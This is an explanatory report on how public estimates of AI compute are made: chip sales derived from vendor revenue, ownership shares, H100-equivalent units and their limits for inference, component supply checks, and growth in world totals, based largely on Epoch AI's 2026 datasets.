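# Tracking Inference Compute and Who Holds AI Chips

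## What is counted and what is missing

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic of artificial intelligence. The best known are the American company Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). Google designs the TPU, Amazon designs Trainium, and China's Huawei designs Ascend. The computing power of these chips, or "compute", is one of the main inputs to AI. A developer needs it to build a model and again every time somebody uses the model. The word can mean capacity, measured in operations per second, or the amount used, measured in total operations. Researchers and governments track compute because it limits which models a company or country can train and how much work those models can do.

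Public records cover the training of AI models far better than their use. A large training run is usually described in a technical paper, a model card (the description a developer publishes at release) or sometimes a legal filing. Outsiders can often work out the compute from these documents, since training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, keeps a database of more than 3,200 machine-learning systems going back to 1950, with entries for training compute, parameters, dataset size, cost and hardware. Some laws also set their thresholds in training compute. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so the calculation is no harder, but it requires knowing how many tokens were processed and by which model. Companies seldom publish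 token counts and almost never name the model alongside them. Serving customers is also continuous, so there is no end date at which a company would normally write up the total.

Training compute is the number of operations used to produce a model, and databases usually count only the final training run. R&D compute includes everything a developer uses for experiments and training, including failed runs. The well-documented final runs are therefore only a fraction of the compute used in development. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Inference compute is used to run a trained model, either for customers or inside the company that made it. These categories can overlap. For example, a model that writes code for its developer's own researchers uses inference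 compute to support R&D.

### Five questions about one chip

Consider a Trainium2 chip in Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon supplies to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

Amazon designs Trainium chips and installs them in its own buildings rather than selling them as Nvidia sells GPUs, so the accounts show no chip purchases by outside customers. Epoch AI is less confident in its estimates for Trainium than for any other designer's chips, although large Trainium sites set a firm minimum for the count.

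When a developer rents chips from a cloud company such as Amazon, Epoch AI counts the cloud company as their owner. It doesn't apply a strict legal test. Legal title can be complicated because outside investors co-own some data centres through joint ventures, and others serve as collateral for loans.

Chips at the main Rainier campus are in Indiana. A site of that size is hard to hide, but the large data centres whose locations Epoch AI has mapped hold only a minority of the world's AI compute.

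Anthropic almost certainly uses the campus. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) bases this on wide reporting that Amazon built the campus for Anthropic, and presumes that Anthropic is its sole or main user.

Public evidence does not show what a chip is used for. Anthropic could train a model on an Amazon-owned chip one week and use the same chip to answer customers the next, and Amazon's ownership records would look the same.

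This chip is classified differently by owner, host country and user, though all three are American. The distinction matters more politically when they are not. Suppose a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips that an American cloud company owns and keeps in a third country. Those chips count as American by owner, as the third country's by location, and as Chinese by user. US export controls generally permit this arrangement, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions screening, and Epoch AI excludes it from its estimates of smuggling.

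Within one country, too, ownership does not always show who uses chips or for what. SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Google's own chips serve its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, its advertising and search products, and outside cloud customers. Epoch AI says it does not know which of these uses is largest at the hyperscalers, the few companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and sometimes Oracle) that own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the leading developers use only a minority of the total.

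The term "user" also needs to be defined. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own customers, and OpenAI cannot redirect those chips to research. According to Epoch AI, including or excluding such capacity in the developer's total could change the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10–25%.

### One unit for different chips

A plain count of chips would treat a TPU and a Trainium as equals. Most public estimates convert them into H100-equivalents, or H100e, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024:

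$$\text{H100e} = \text{number of chips} \times \frac{\text{rated 8-bit operations per second of one chip}}{\text{rated 8-bit operations per second of one H100}}$$

"8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers a chip handles, and the format is now common in both training and inference. The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Amazon's Trainium2 is rated at 1,299 trillion, about 0.66 of an H100, so one million Trainium2s count as about 660,000 H100e. For chips that don't support 8-bit operations, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit rating.

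The unit suits training better than inference because of the way a language model produces text. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) examines Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips. The chips first process the whole prompt in parallel. Then they generate the answer one token at a time, and at every step they fetch the model's parameters, about 500 gigabytes, from memory again. Each stage takes as long as the slower of two tasks, arithmetic and moving data.

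If 100 users each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back, Epoch AI's formulas imply that reading the prompts takes about 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and only about one millisecond of data movement. Writing the answers takes more than 900 milliseconds of data movement and about 50 of arithmetic. Doubling the chips' operations per second without changing their memory would therefore double the reading speed but not speed up writing. Training resembles reading because it processes long stretches of text in parallel, so rated operations per second are a better guide to training speed than to writing speed.

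Memory size matters as well as memory speed, because the rack has to store working data for every open request, which limits how many users it can serve at once. An 8,000-token prompt takes around 280 megabytes. The 128,000-token prompts that represent long agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, take sixteen times as much.

H100e still has some use for measuring inference. Operators can process one group's prompts while generating another group's answers, and in the idealised version of Epoch AI's model, arithmetic becomes the limit again above roughly 870 simultaneous users per rack. With 25,000-token prompts, that threshold falls to 130. How well H100e indicates inference capacity depends on the workload, which outsiders rarely know.

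Measuring chips by operations alone can produce a very large error. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposed an index for Epoch AI that also includes memory and the links between chips. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that, on this index, an Nvidia GB300 has about 25 times the H100's capacity for agent work, though its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. Wiring accounts for part of this gap, since chips of the same generation each deliver about 1.9 times as much in groups of 72 as in groups of eight.

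That figure of 25 comes from a model, but measurements also show a large gap. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, replays real coding sessions on a system and measures how many agents it can sustain at set speeds. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a ratio of about 41. In H100e, an H200 counts as exactly one H100. These tests use very large models, which favour the newer racks, and smaller models would probably narrow the gap. Still, a world total in H100e must understate the growth in inference capacity as newer chips replace older ones. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applied the index to sales data and found that capacity for agent work rose 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute rose 2.6-fold.

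Chips also run below their rated speed in real work. When Epoch AI fitted its inference model to 111 test runs on Nvidia chips, the best fit had them achieving 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. This shortfall would cancel out of the H100e ratio only if it were the same share for every chip, but it varies with software. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns that a model designed for one generation of Nvidia chips may not make full use of AMD's chips, or even of Nvidia's next generation. Google has an interest in saying so because it rents out a rival chip, but counting in H100e still overstates the performance of chips with less mature software.

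A better single number for inference is hard to find. Nexithon Technologies cites tests in which Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system produced nearly 49,000 tokens per second while handling 1,536 simultaneous requests, or about 32 per user. With five requests, the total fell to 804, but each user got 161. Any figure for inference capacity therefore depends on the speed that users will accept. It also depends on the kind of task, since *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that the balance of arithmetic and memory that agents need varies widely from one use to another.

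### Sales, stock and delay

Quarterly chip sales are a flow, and adding up all the quarters gives cumulative sales. Most people want to know the installed stock, which is the number of chips working in data centres on a given date. Cumulative sales are the usual proxy for it.

The number of chips delivered and the number in use differ mainly because of delay. Epoch AI tries to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, largely from chip vendors' revenue. A vendor books revenue when hardware reaches its immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers for others. Installation then takes weeks or months. In its model of OpenAI's fleet, Epoch AI allows between half a quarter and two quarters from sale to use.

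The delay between the sale of chips and their installation matters because sales are growing quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales had always grown at that rate, the latest quarter would account for about a fifth of all the compute ever sold. The installed stock would then be about a fifth below cumulative sales with a one-quarter delay, and more than a third below with a two-quarter delay.

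The same growth makes worn-out chips a minor problem. At 2.5-fold growth a year, about 84% of all compute ever sold would be less than two years old. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips because, by its account, they barely change the total.

Epoch AI also reports that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which means doubling every seven months instead of nine. The two doubling times are consistent because the seven-month figure measures the accumulated stock, including the surge of 2023, while the nine-month figure measures flow.

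### How the ranges arise

Nearly all of these figures are estimates. Many come with a 90% interval, a range that the estimators believe has a 90% chance of containing the true value. They usually calculate it with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws each uncertain input at random from its plausible range and calculates the answer. The median result becomes the headline figure, and the interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

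Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2024 comes down to two inputs. One is the rate at which Anthropic was spending on cloud computing, about $3.58 billion a year, with an interval of $2.73 billion to $4.47 billion. The other is the price of an hour on one H100-equivalent, about $1.95, with an interval of $1.51 to $2.52. A year has 8,760 hours, so

$$\frac{\$3.58\ \text{billion}}{\$1.95 \times 8{,}760} \approx 209{,}000\ \text{H100e}.$$

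Pairing the lowest spending with the highest price gives about 124,000, and the opposite pairing gives 338,000. The simulation's interval is narrower, at 145,000 to 298,000, because two independent draws are rarely at opposite extremes.

An interval covers only the uncertainties included in the model. If the press report behind the spending figure had the wrong year, the simulation would not account for the error. When Epoch AI gives no interval, it is because it has no probabilistic model for the number, not because the number is certain. Most of its intervals for chip sales span a factor of about two.

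The estimated ranges for two companies' chip holdings can overlap even when it is clear which company holds more. Suppose one company holds 30% of Nvidia's chips and another holds 20%, and the total is between 6 and 12 million. The first company then holds 1.8 to 3.6 million chips and the second holds 1.2 to 2.4 million. These ranges overlap, but the first company holds more at every possible total because both holdings are shares of the same total.

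### Where the public figures come from

Until 2026 most of the five questions had no regularly updated public answer. Epoch AI released a series of datasets that year, each with its own question:

- January, AI Chip Sales: how many chips have the main designers sold, and how much compute do they add up to?
- April, AI Chip Owners: which companies own that compute?
- May, AI Chip Components: how much of the scarce inputs (advanced silicon wafers, chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory) does each designer consume?
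- September, AI Chip Users: how much compute do the leading developers use?
- October, AI Chip Imports: in which countries do the chips end up?

The components dataset covers the parts of the supply chain upstream of the chip that Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes as limiting production. No dataset in the series is devoted to what the chips are used for. The users dataset comes closest, and Epoch AI published it alongside a rough split of OpenAI's compute between R&D and inference.

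Epoch AI produces most of the public figures, and other institutions build on them. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data to chart AI computing clusters by country, and cautioned that the Chinese numbers were lower bounds. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from an investment firm, gives a second, narrower count of Nvidia GPUs by owner or operator, divided into deployed, installing and announced.

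Epoch AI publishes its data and much of its code, so outsiders can check its reasoning. The inputs are harder to check, since many are press reports or the public portion of paid analysts' research. The datasets also depend on one another. Epoch divides up its sales figures to get the ownership figures, and it uses Nvidia's mix of chips from the sales data to make its estimate for OpenAI. An error in the sales data would affect both, so agreement among these datasets is weaker confirmation than agreement with a count someone else made from different evidence.

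## Company accounts and component supply: chips sold and who owns them

Nvidia publishes its revenue but not a quarterly count of the AI chips it sells. Analysts and journalists report roughly what customers pay for each model, so outsiders can estimate the count by dividing revenue by price. Epoch AI built most of its AI Chip Sales dataset this way.

### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

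Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue separately from its revenue from gaming cards and chips for cars. Data-centre revenue is split into compute (GPUs and servers) and networking (the cables and switches that link them). In the fiscal year ending in January 2025, it totalled $115.3 billion, of which $102.3 billion was compute. Epoch AI excludes the networking revenue, then subtracts another 1–5% for software and cloud services, which Nvidia counts as compute.

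The next step is to split what remains by chip model. Nvidia doesn't publish this breakdown, but its executives tell investors enough to construct one. The Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) dominated sales in 2023 and 2024. Blackwell (the B200 and later the B300) replaced it in 2025 and, according to Nvidia, made up nearly 70% of data-centre compute revenue in the quarter ending that April. Nvidia also sold weakened chips such as the H20, which it designed for China to comply with US export rules.

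Dividing each model's revenue by its average price gives a number of chips, and each chip's rating converts that number to H100e:

$$\text{H100e sold} = \sum_i \frac{R \times s_i}{p_i} \times c_i$$

Here $R$ is the quarter's hardware revenue, $s_i$ is the share of it that came from model $i$, $p_i$ is that model's average price and $c_i$ is the number of H100e in one chip. The table shows the calculation for July to September 2025, using the chip counts and prices that Epoch AI published in January 2026. Epoch AI estimated the sales value for each model because Nvidia reports only the total.

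| Chip | Sales value | Price per chip | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $23.3 billion | $43,000 | 541,000 | 2.53 | 1,367,000 |
| B200 | $12.8 billion | $37,000 | 347,000 | 2.53 | 877,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $3.2 billion | $25,000 | 127,000 | 1 | 127,000 |
| H20 | $0.2 billion | $12,000 | 17,000 | 0.15 | 3,000 |
| Total | $39.5 billion | | 1,032,000 | | 2,373,000 |

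The price is the weakest input. Epoch AI puts the B300's price between $38,000 and $49,000, so $23.3 billion would buy 612,000 chips at the lower price or 475,000 at the higher price. Errors in how revenue is split between chip models matter less, because the models cost broadly similar amounts per unit of compute. If a tenth of the quarter's revenue came from the B300 instead of Hopper, total compute would rise by about 3%.

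Chip prices are hard to estimate, partly because Nvidia sells some chips alone and others inside complete servers. Most Blackwells go into racks of 72. The bank HSBC put the price of a B200 rack at $2.6 million, while SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, put it at $3.2 million to $3.5 million. Part of the rack price covers networking, which the method has already excluded, and part may go to other companies that assemble the rack. Epoch AI estimates $33,000 to $42,000 per B200 and calls its last adjustment to that range "somewhat unprincipled".

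Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 6 million Blackwells through October 2025, excluding China. This gave outsiders a rare chance to test Epoch AI's model. Huang counted each of the two silicon dies in a Blackwell as a GPU, so his 6 million Blackwells is 3 million chips in the usual sense. The model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its total was within about 2% of Huang's by number of chips but around 7% too low in H100e, because it overcounted Hoppers and undercounted the more powerful Blackwells.

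This test is not fully independent, because Epoch AI took Huang's disclosure into account when it set its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025. He had also said that the Hoppers brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. The Blackwell comparison is a better test of the method, and there the model's estimate was about 15% too low. Either Epoch AI's Blackwell price was too high or it had assigned too much revenue to Hopper.

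### Chips without a public price

AMD, Nvidia's nearest rival in chips for general sale, reports revenue from AI chips and ordinary server processors as a single figure. Epoch AI starts from AMD's statement that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024 and estimates the AI share of later quarters. For April to June 2025, that share could be 25% to 40%, so the estimate of how many AI chips AMD sold is less certain than Nvidia's, even before accounting for uncertainty about prices.

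Google's spending on TPUs takes more steps to estimate. Google buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that handles the physical design and orders production. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 fiscal year and said that custom processors made up 65–70% of it, or $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Meta was the other large customer. Its spending of about $987 million is public only because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. Subtracting that amount leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

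No TPU price list exists, so Epoch AI estimates what each version costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit:

$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{manufacturing cost}}{1 - \text{gross margin}}$$

A TPUv7 costs an estimated $4,600 to $5,500 to make. If it costs $5,000, a 50% margin gives a price of $10,000 and a 65% margin gives about $14,300. Epoch AI's median estimate of the price is $12,000. One research firm estimates $8,000, in which case the same revenue would mean 50% more chips than at $12,000. It is also uncertain how many TPUs of each version Google bought, because Epoch AI's estimate of the mix relies heavily on conversations with industry experts.

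Estimating TPU sales from Broadcom's AI chip revenue became harder during 2026, when Google stopped being nearly the only customer. Each new customer's spending is another unknown that has to be subtracted from the total. The Stack's *Broadcom's revenue booms, but AI labs need help buying custom chips* reports that six custom-chip customers accounted for most of a 221% rise in that revenue. According to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, Tan told investors that OpenAI's chip would enter production late in the year and that two other customers would start receiving theirs at about the same time.

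There are no sales of Amazon's Trainium chips to observe. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated from the size of Amazon's Project Rainier sites that the company had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, and said it was "relatively confident" that the total was above 2 million. The next month, Amazon disclosed a total of just over 1.4 million. Epoch AI adopted Amazon's figure and reported that its own estimate had been too high by a factor of about 1.8. The error was roughly 0.7 million H100e, a small share of the world total but a large share of Amazon's.

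The weak step was extrapolating from two campuses to the whole fleet. Epoch AI estimated that the two sites held about a million chips, then had to guess what share of Anthropic's Trainium2s were there and what share of all Trainium2s Anthropic used. It later turned this reasoning into a formal model, which gave an estimate of 1.9 million with an interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure falls just inside that interval.

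Epoch AI bases its Huawei figures on other analysts' estimates, which disagree. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the older Ascend 910B and 653,000 of the stronger 910C. The brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each, and the US Commerce Department put the total for all Ascends at 200,000. Epoch AI chose about 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs, mainly because SemiAnalysis had published the most detail, and arrived at 530,000 H100e with an interval of 450,000 to 620,000. Bernstein's numbers, converted the same way, give about 390,000 H100e, so the interval does not cover the full range of analysts' estimates. Epoch AI warns users not to take its unit ranges for Huawei too literally.

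Sales by Cambricon, a much smaller Chinese designer, are easier to count because the company reports them in its annual report. It sold 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Epoch AI uses revenue from small embedded chips to estimate that they made up about 7,200 of these, which leaves about 110,000 data-centre chips, or about 29,000 H100e. The dataset leaves out several other designers, including Meta, which has deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, most of them probably far weaker than an H100. Epoch AI thinks the missing designers together account for less than 10% of the world's AI compute, based partly on what it calls tacit knowledge.

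### What the component supply allows

Designers cannot sell more chips than they have parts for, so the supply of parts is another check on these numbers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks three of these parts. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the processor circuits on silicon discs called wafers and cuts each wafer into dies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the die and feed it data. TSMC then joins the die and the memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, in a packaging process called CoWoS.

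A bill of materials lists how much of each part one chip needs. Memory is the simplest case. A B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, so the 541,000 B300s in the worked quarter needed about 156 million gigabytes. At the usual $10 to $20 per gigabyte, that is $1.6 billion to $3.1 billion of memory. Wafers need one more input, the yield, which is the share of dies that work:

$$\text{wafers} = \frac{\text{chips} \times \text{dies per chip}}{\text{dies per wafer} \times \text{yield}}$$

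Suppose a wafer has room for 60 dies and each chip needs two. A yield of 80% gives 24 chips per wafer, and a yield of 60% gives 18. Making 900,000 chips would take 37,500 wafers at the higher yield and 50,000 at the lower. Manufacturers rarely disclose yields, so Epoch AI estimates them from public specifications and analysts' reports.

Timing adds more error. Epoch AI assumes that a chip uses its wafer 12 weeks before it is sold, and its packaging and memory eight weeks before. Some chips are unfinished or unsold when a quarter ends. A half-built Blackwell, for example, has used a wafer but no memory yet. Nvidia and AMD report their inventories in dollars, so Epoch AI has to guess how much of that value is AI chips and how close those chips are to being finished. For these reasons, it trusts its annual component figures more than its quarterly ones.

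Component supply limits how many chips could have been sold, and some parts set a tighter limit than others. The four designers in the dataset (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output in late 2024 and early 2025, so their true sales in that period cannot have been much higher than the estimates. As TSMC expanded, their share fell to 80–85%, which would leave room for about a fifth more chips. Memory then became the scarcest part, and the four used nearly all of the supply in the second half of 2025. Advanced wafers are almost useless as a check because the four took only about 11% of the supply, while phones, computers and networking equipment took most of the rest.

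For 2025 as a whole, Epoch AI's simulations put the chance that the four designers' estimated demand exceeded supply at almost zero for packaging and about 5% for memory. The sales figures are therefore physically possible. They could still be too low, because the components in any uncounted chips would appear to have been used by someone else. In late 2024, 38% of the memory supply was unaccounted for. Epoch AI links this to reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory ahead of US export controls, but an undercount of American chips would also have left memory unaccounted for.

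Only half of the comparison is independent, because the demand side starts from the chip sales it is supposed to test. Estimates that start from suppliers are more useful. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast that Amazon would get about 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. Epoch AI's first sales table listed 2 million, but after Amazon's disclosure, Epoch AI cut its 2025 figure to about 1.1 million. The packaging forecast, made almost a year earlier, had been much closer than Epoch AI's first estimate, which was based on buildings.

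Component costs also show how much of a chip's price is profit. The four designers' chips used about $52 billion of components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, while customers paid hundreds of billions of dollars for AI chips. A B200 costs around $6,400 to make and sells for roughly six times as much. Production cost is therefore a poor guide to Nvidia's prices, although it is the best available guide to the price of TPUs.

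### World totals and how fast they grow

Epoch AI opened its sales dataset on January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave the first headline figure, more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e) sold. Those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average power consumption, not counting the rest of the server or cooling.

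By the spring, Epoch AI's total was about 20 million. Most of the increase did not come from chips sold between the two publications, because Nvidia's figures in the January data ended in October 2025 and the later total ran to the end of December. The cut to the Trainium figure also reduced the later total. Both totals count chips sold by some point in 2025, so using their publication dates to calculate growth would give the wrong rate.

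Newspapers add to the confusion by counting chips instead of H100e. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes a July 2026 *New York Times* article that cited Epoch AI for a figure of about 20 million AI chips in the world's data centres. This matches the 20 million H100e sold by December, but probably by coincidence or through a mix-up of units, since Nvidia's average chip in the quarter used in the worked example was worth 2.3 H100e and sales continued for another seven months after December.

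Epoch AI last updated the sales data on its *AI chips* page on November 24, 2026. In one of the newest results, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. The number of chips rose 65% from the previous quarter, but their total compute doubled because Google had moved to more powerful versions. That quarter's shipments had half as much compute as all the TPUs Google held at the end of 2025.

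A rough extrapolation puts the world total at a little over 40 million H100e by the end of September 2026. The January table shows sales of about 9.7 million H100e in the first nine months of 2025, or 9.2 million with Trainium corrected. If sales over the same months of 2026 were 2.5 times as large, in line with the recent trend, they added about 23 million to the 20 million already sold. If sales only doubled, the total would be around 38 million.

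The doubling times of seven and nine months both describe additions to computing capacity. Epoch AI presents the faster rate as growth in total available capacity, but it fitted that trend to quarterly sales. The two estimates differ mainly in the period they cover. Epoch AI reports that quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. A trend line that starts in 2022 includes that surge.

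Even so, a stock really can double every seven months while additions double every nine. Imagine an industry that sells 1 unit of compute in its first year, 6 in its second, and 2.5 times as much in every later year:

| Year | Sold that year | Growth in sales | Total sold so far | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | 1 | |
| 2 | 6 | 6.0× | 7 | 7.0× |
| 3 | 15 | 2.5× | 22 | 3.1× |
| 4 | 37.5 | 2.5× | 59.5 | 2.7× |

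In the third year, sales double about every nine months, but the total doubles about every seven because the boom has made annual sales large relative to the earlier stock. The gap closes as that stock grows relative to annual sales. Actual cumulative sales follow this pattern, having tripled from about 6.7 million H100e at the end of 2024 to 20 million a year later, which is a doubling about every seven and a half months. If annual sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the doubling time of the total will lengthen towards nine months.

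It is unclear whether additions will keep that pace. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had booked no sales of Rubin, its successor to Blackwell, by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

### Dividing the chips among owners

Epoch AI works out who owns the chips by dividing the sales total among buyers. Nvidia tells investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, generally around half. In most quarters it calls these customers "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter that ended in January 2026 it referred to "hyperscalers", which adds Meta. The share for that quarter is therefore not directly comparable with the others, even if it is still around half.

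Nvidia does not report how much of its revenue comes from each major customer, so Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in January 2025, Meta at 9.3%, Amazon at 7.5% and Google's parent company at 5.6%. The research firm Omdia instead estimated the number of chips, at 485,000 for Microsoft and 224,000 for Meta in 2024. Epoch AI averages the estimates and rescales them to shares of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which puts Microsoft at about 21% and Meta at about 11%.

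Those estimates were already becoming outdated by 2025, when Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute as in 2024. Epoch AI used capital spending to update them. Meta and Microsoft buy most of their AI chips from Nvidia, so their Nvidia purchases should make up a steady or rising share of their capital spending. If Meta had stayed at 11% of Nvidia's revenue, that share would have fallen in 2025, during an AI building boom. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised its estimate for Meta to about 13% of Nvidia's revenue. Oracle spent about half as much as Meta, but a larger share of it on computers because it leases its buildings, so Epoch AI estimated that Oracle made up 7–8% of Nvidia's revenue. The method works badly for Google and Amazon, whose capital spending also covers their own chips and, at Amazon, warehouses for its retail business.

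The hyperscalers also pay less per chip. SemiAnalysis reports discounts of 5–10% compared with smaller cloud companies. If big buyers make up a share $h$ of the market and get a discount $d$, each of their dollars buys more chips than the average price would imply, by a factor of

$$\frac{1 - hd}{1 - d}.$$

With $h$ at one half, the factor is between 1.03 and 1.06. In the worked quarter, Microsoft's 21% share of the chips made for customers outside China comes to about 498,000 H100e before the adjustment and 511,000 to 526,000 after it. The discount shifts estimated chips between owners but does not change the world total, because the average price already includes it. But larger secret discounts would lower the average price itself, and the world would then hold more chips than the estimates show.

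Epoch AI treats two Nvidia customers, xAI and CoreWeave, separately because they reveal more. It estimates xAI's share from the capacity of its data centres. CoreWeave is the largest of the "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. It disclosed that it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. It grew to 850 megawatts in 2025 but did not give a new chip count, so Epoch AI divided the added power by the electricity each chip model needs and estimated that about 781,000 H100e were in operation. At typical rental prices and with the chips in use 80% of the time, a fleet of that size would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, compared with the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

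Epoch AI assigns every Trainium to Amazon and, through 2025, every TPU to Google, so it doesn't need to divide these custom chips among owners. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google is the world's largest owner of AI compute, with around 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the total. Almost 4 million of those are TPUs, with an interval of 3.1 million to 4.5 million. Google's lead therefore depends on the cost model for TPUs, and a ranking by inference capacity could differ.

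Epoch AI calculates that the five hyperscalers, including Oracle, owned 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. An error of five percentage points in the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's chips would change their overall share by about three points, which is less than the eight-point rise. The data leave out Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, which would raise the hyperscalers' share if counted, and chips designed by start-ups such as Cerebras, which would lower it.

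The 71% share may not keep rising. Nvidia said that customers other than the top five led its growth in the quarter that ended in January 2026. Companies other than Google are also starting to own TPUs. Anthropic, which had rented them, placed $21 billion of orders for its own, and Epoch AI expects it to end up with 10–20% of the TPUs made in 2026. Outside financing may also make it harder to tell who owns the chips. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone are helping to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic, with a first $35 billion already in place for Anthropic. Depending on the contracts, the developer, its lenders or a separate company could hold title to those chips.

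### The "Other" category

Epoch AI subtracts the chips held by hyperscalers, CoreWeave, xAI and Chinese buyers and labels the rest "Other". For Nvidia, "Other" is roughly a quarter of all compute sold, or at least 3 million H100e at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used less than 4 million at the time, so the unassigned chips are nearly enough to supply a second set of leading developers. Nothing suggests any one buyer controls them, however.

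Dozens of smaller neoclouds may own most of this group. Another part is in what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the US support to build up their countries' own capacity. These projects made up 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Governments usually promote them, while private companies own the chips. Many of those companies are neoclouds, so adding the two groups together would count some chips twice. Tesla is one of the few named owners. It reported 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025 but didn't explain how it converted its chips to that unit.

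The "Other" category can obscure facts that matter for policy, such as smuggling and who controls rented chips. If a small cloud company in Asia buys servers and passes them on to China, the original sale looks like any other sale to a small cloud company. Epoch AI therefore shows its estimate of smuggled chips separately, and assumes that none came from the shares of the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI. Meta began renting outside capacity in late 2025, and chips it rents from a small neocloud count as that neocloud's.

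Errors elsewhere in the estimates also affect "Other." If the five hyperscalers owned 65% of Nvidia's compute instead of about 60%, "Other" would shrink by a fifth. Timing also affects it, because Epoch AI counts most chips when Nvidia sells them but most of xAI's when they start running. A B300 that xAI has bought but not yet switched on therefore counts toward the world total but not xAI's share, so it falls into "Other." This category is best read as the part of the market that nobody has traced, and a change in it from one quarter to the next may not mean that small owners gained or lost anything.

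### Warehouses, scrapped chips and paid research

Sales figures don't show whether buyers have put the chips into service. Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer critical of the AI boom, asks where they have all gone in *Where're All The AI Chips?* (2026). Some are certainly idle. Epoch AI estimates that if chips take one quarter to go into service, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running. The other 4 million would be worth around $60 billion if they were all Blackwells, but their actual value is lower because some were cheaper TPUs.

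Some evidence suggests that chips did not usually wait longer than that in 2025. A $40,000 chip earns nothing in storage and soon loses value as newer models come out. CoreWeave said it deployed more than 50,000 Blackwells within weeks of getting access to finished buildings. In Epoch AI's model of the company, only about 8% of its compute was waiting for power at the end of 2025, and its revenue is consistent with most of its chips being in use. But CoreWeave specializes in installing chips quickly, and no hyperscaler publishes enough data for a similar estimate. Neither the sales nor the ownership figures include Nvidia's own unsold stock, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

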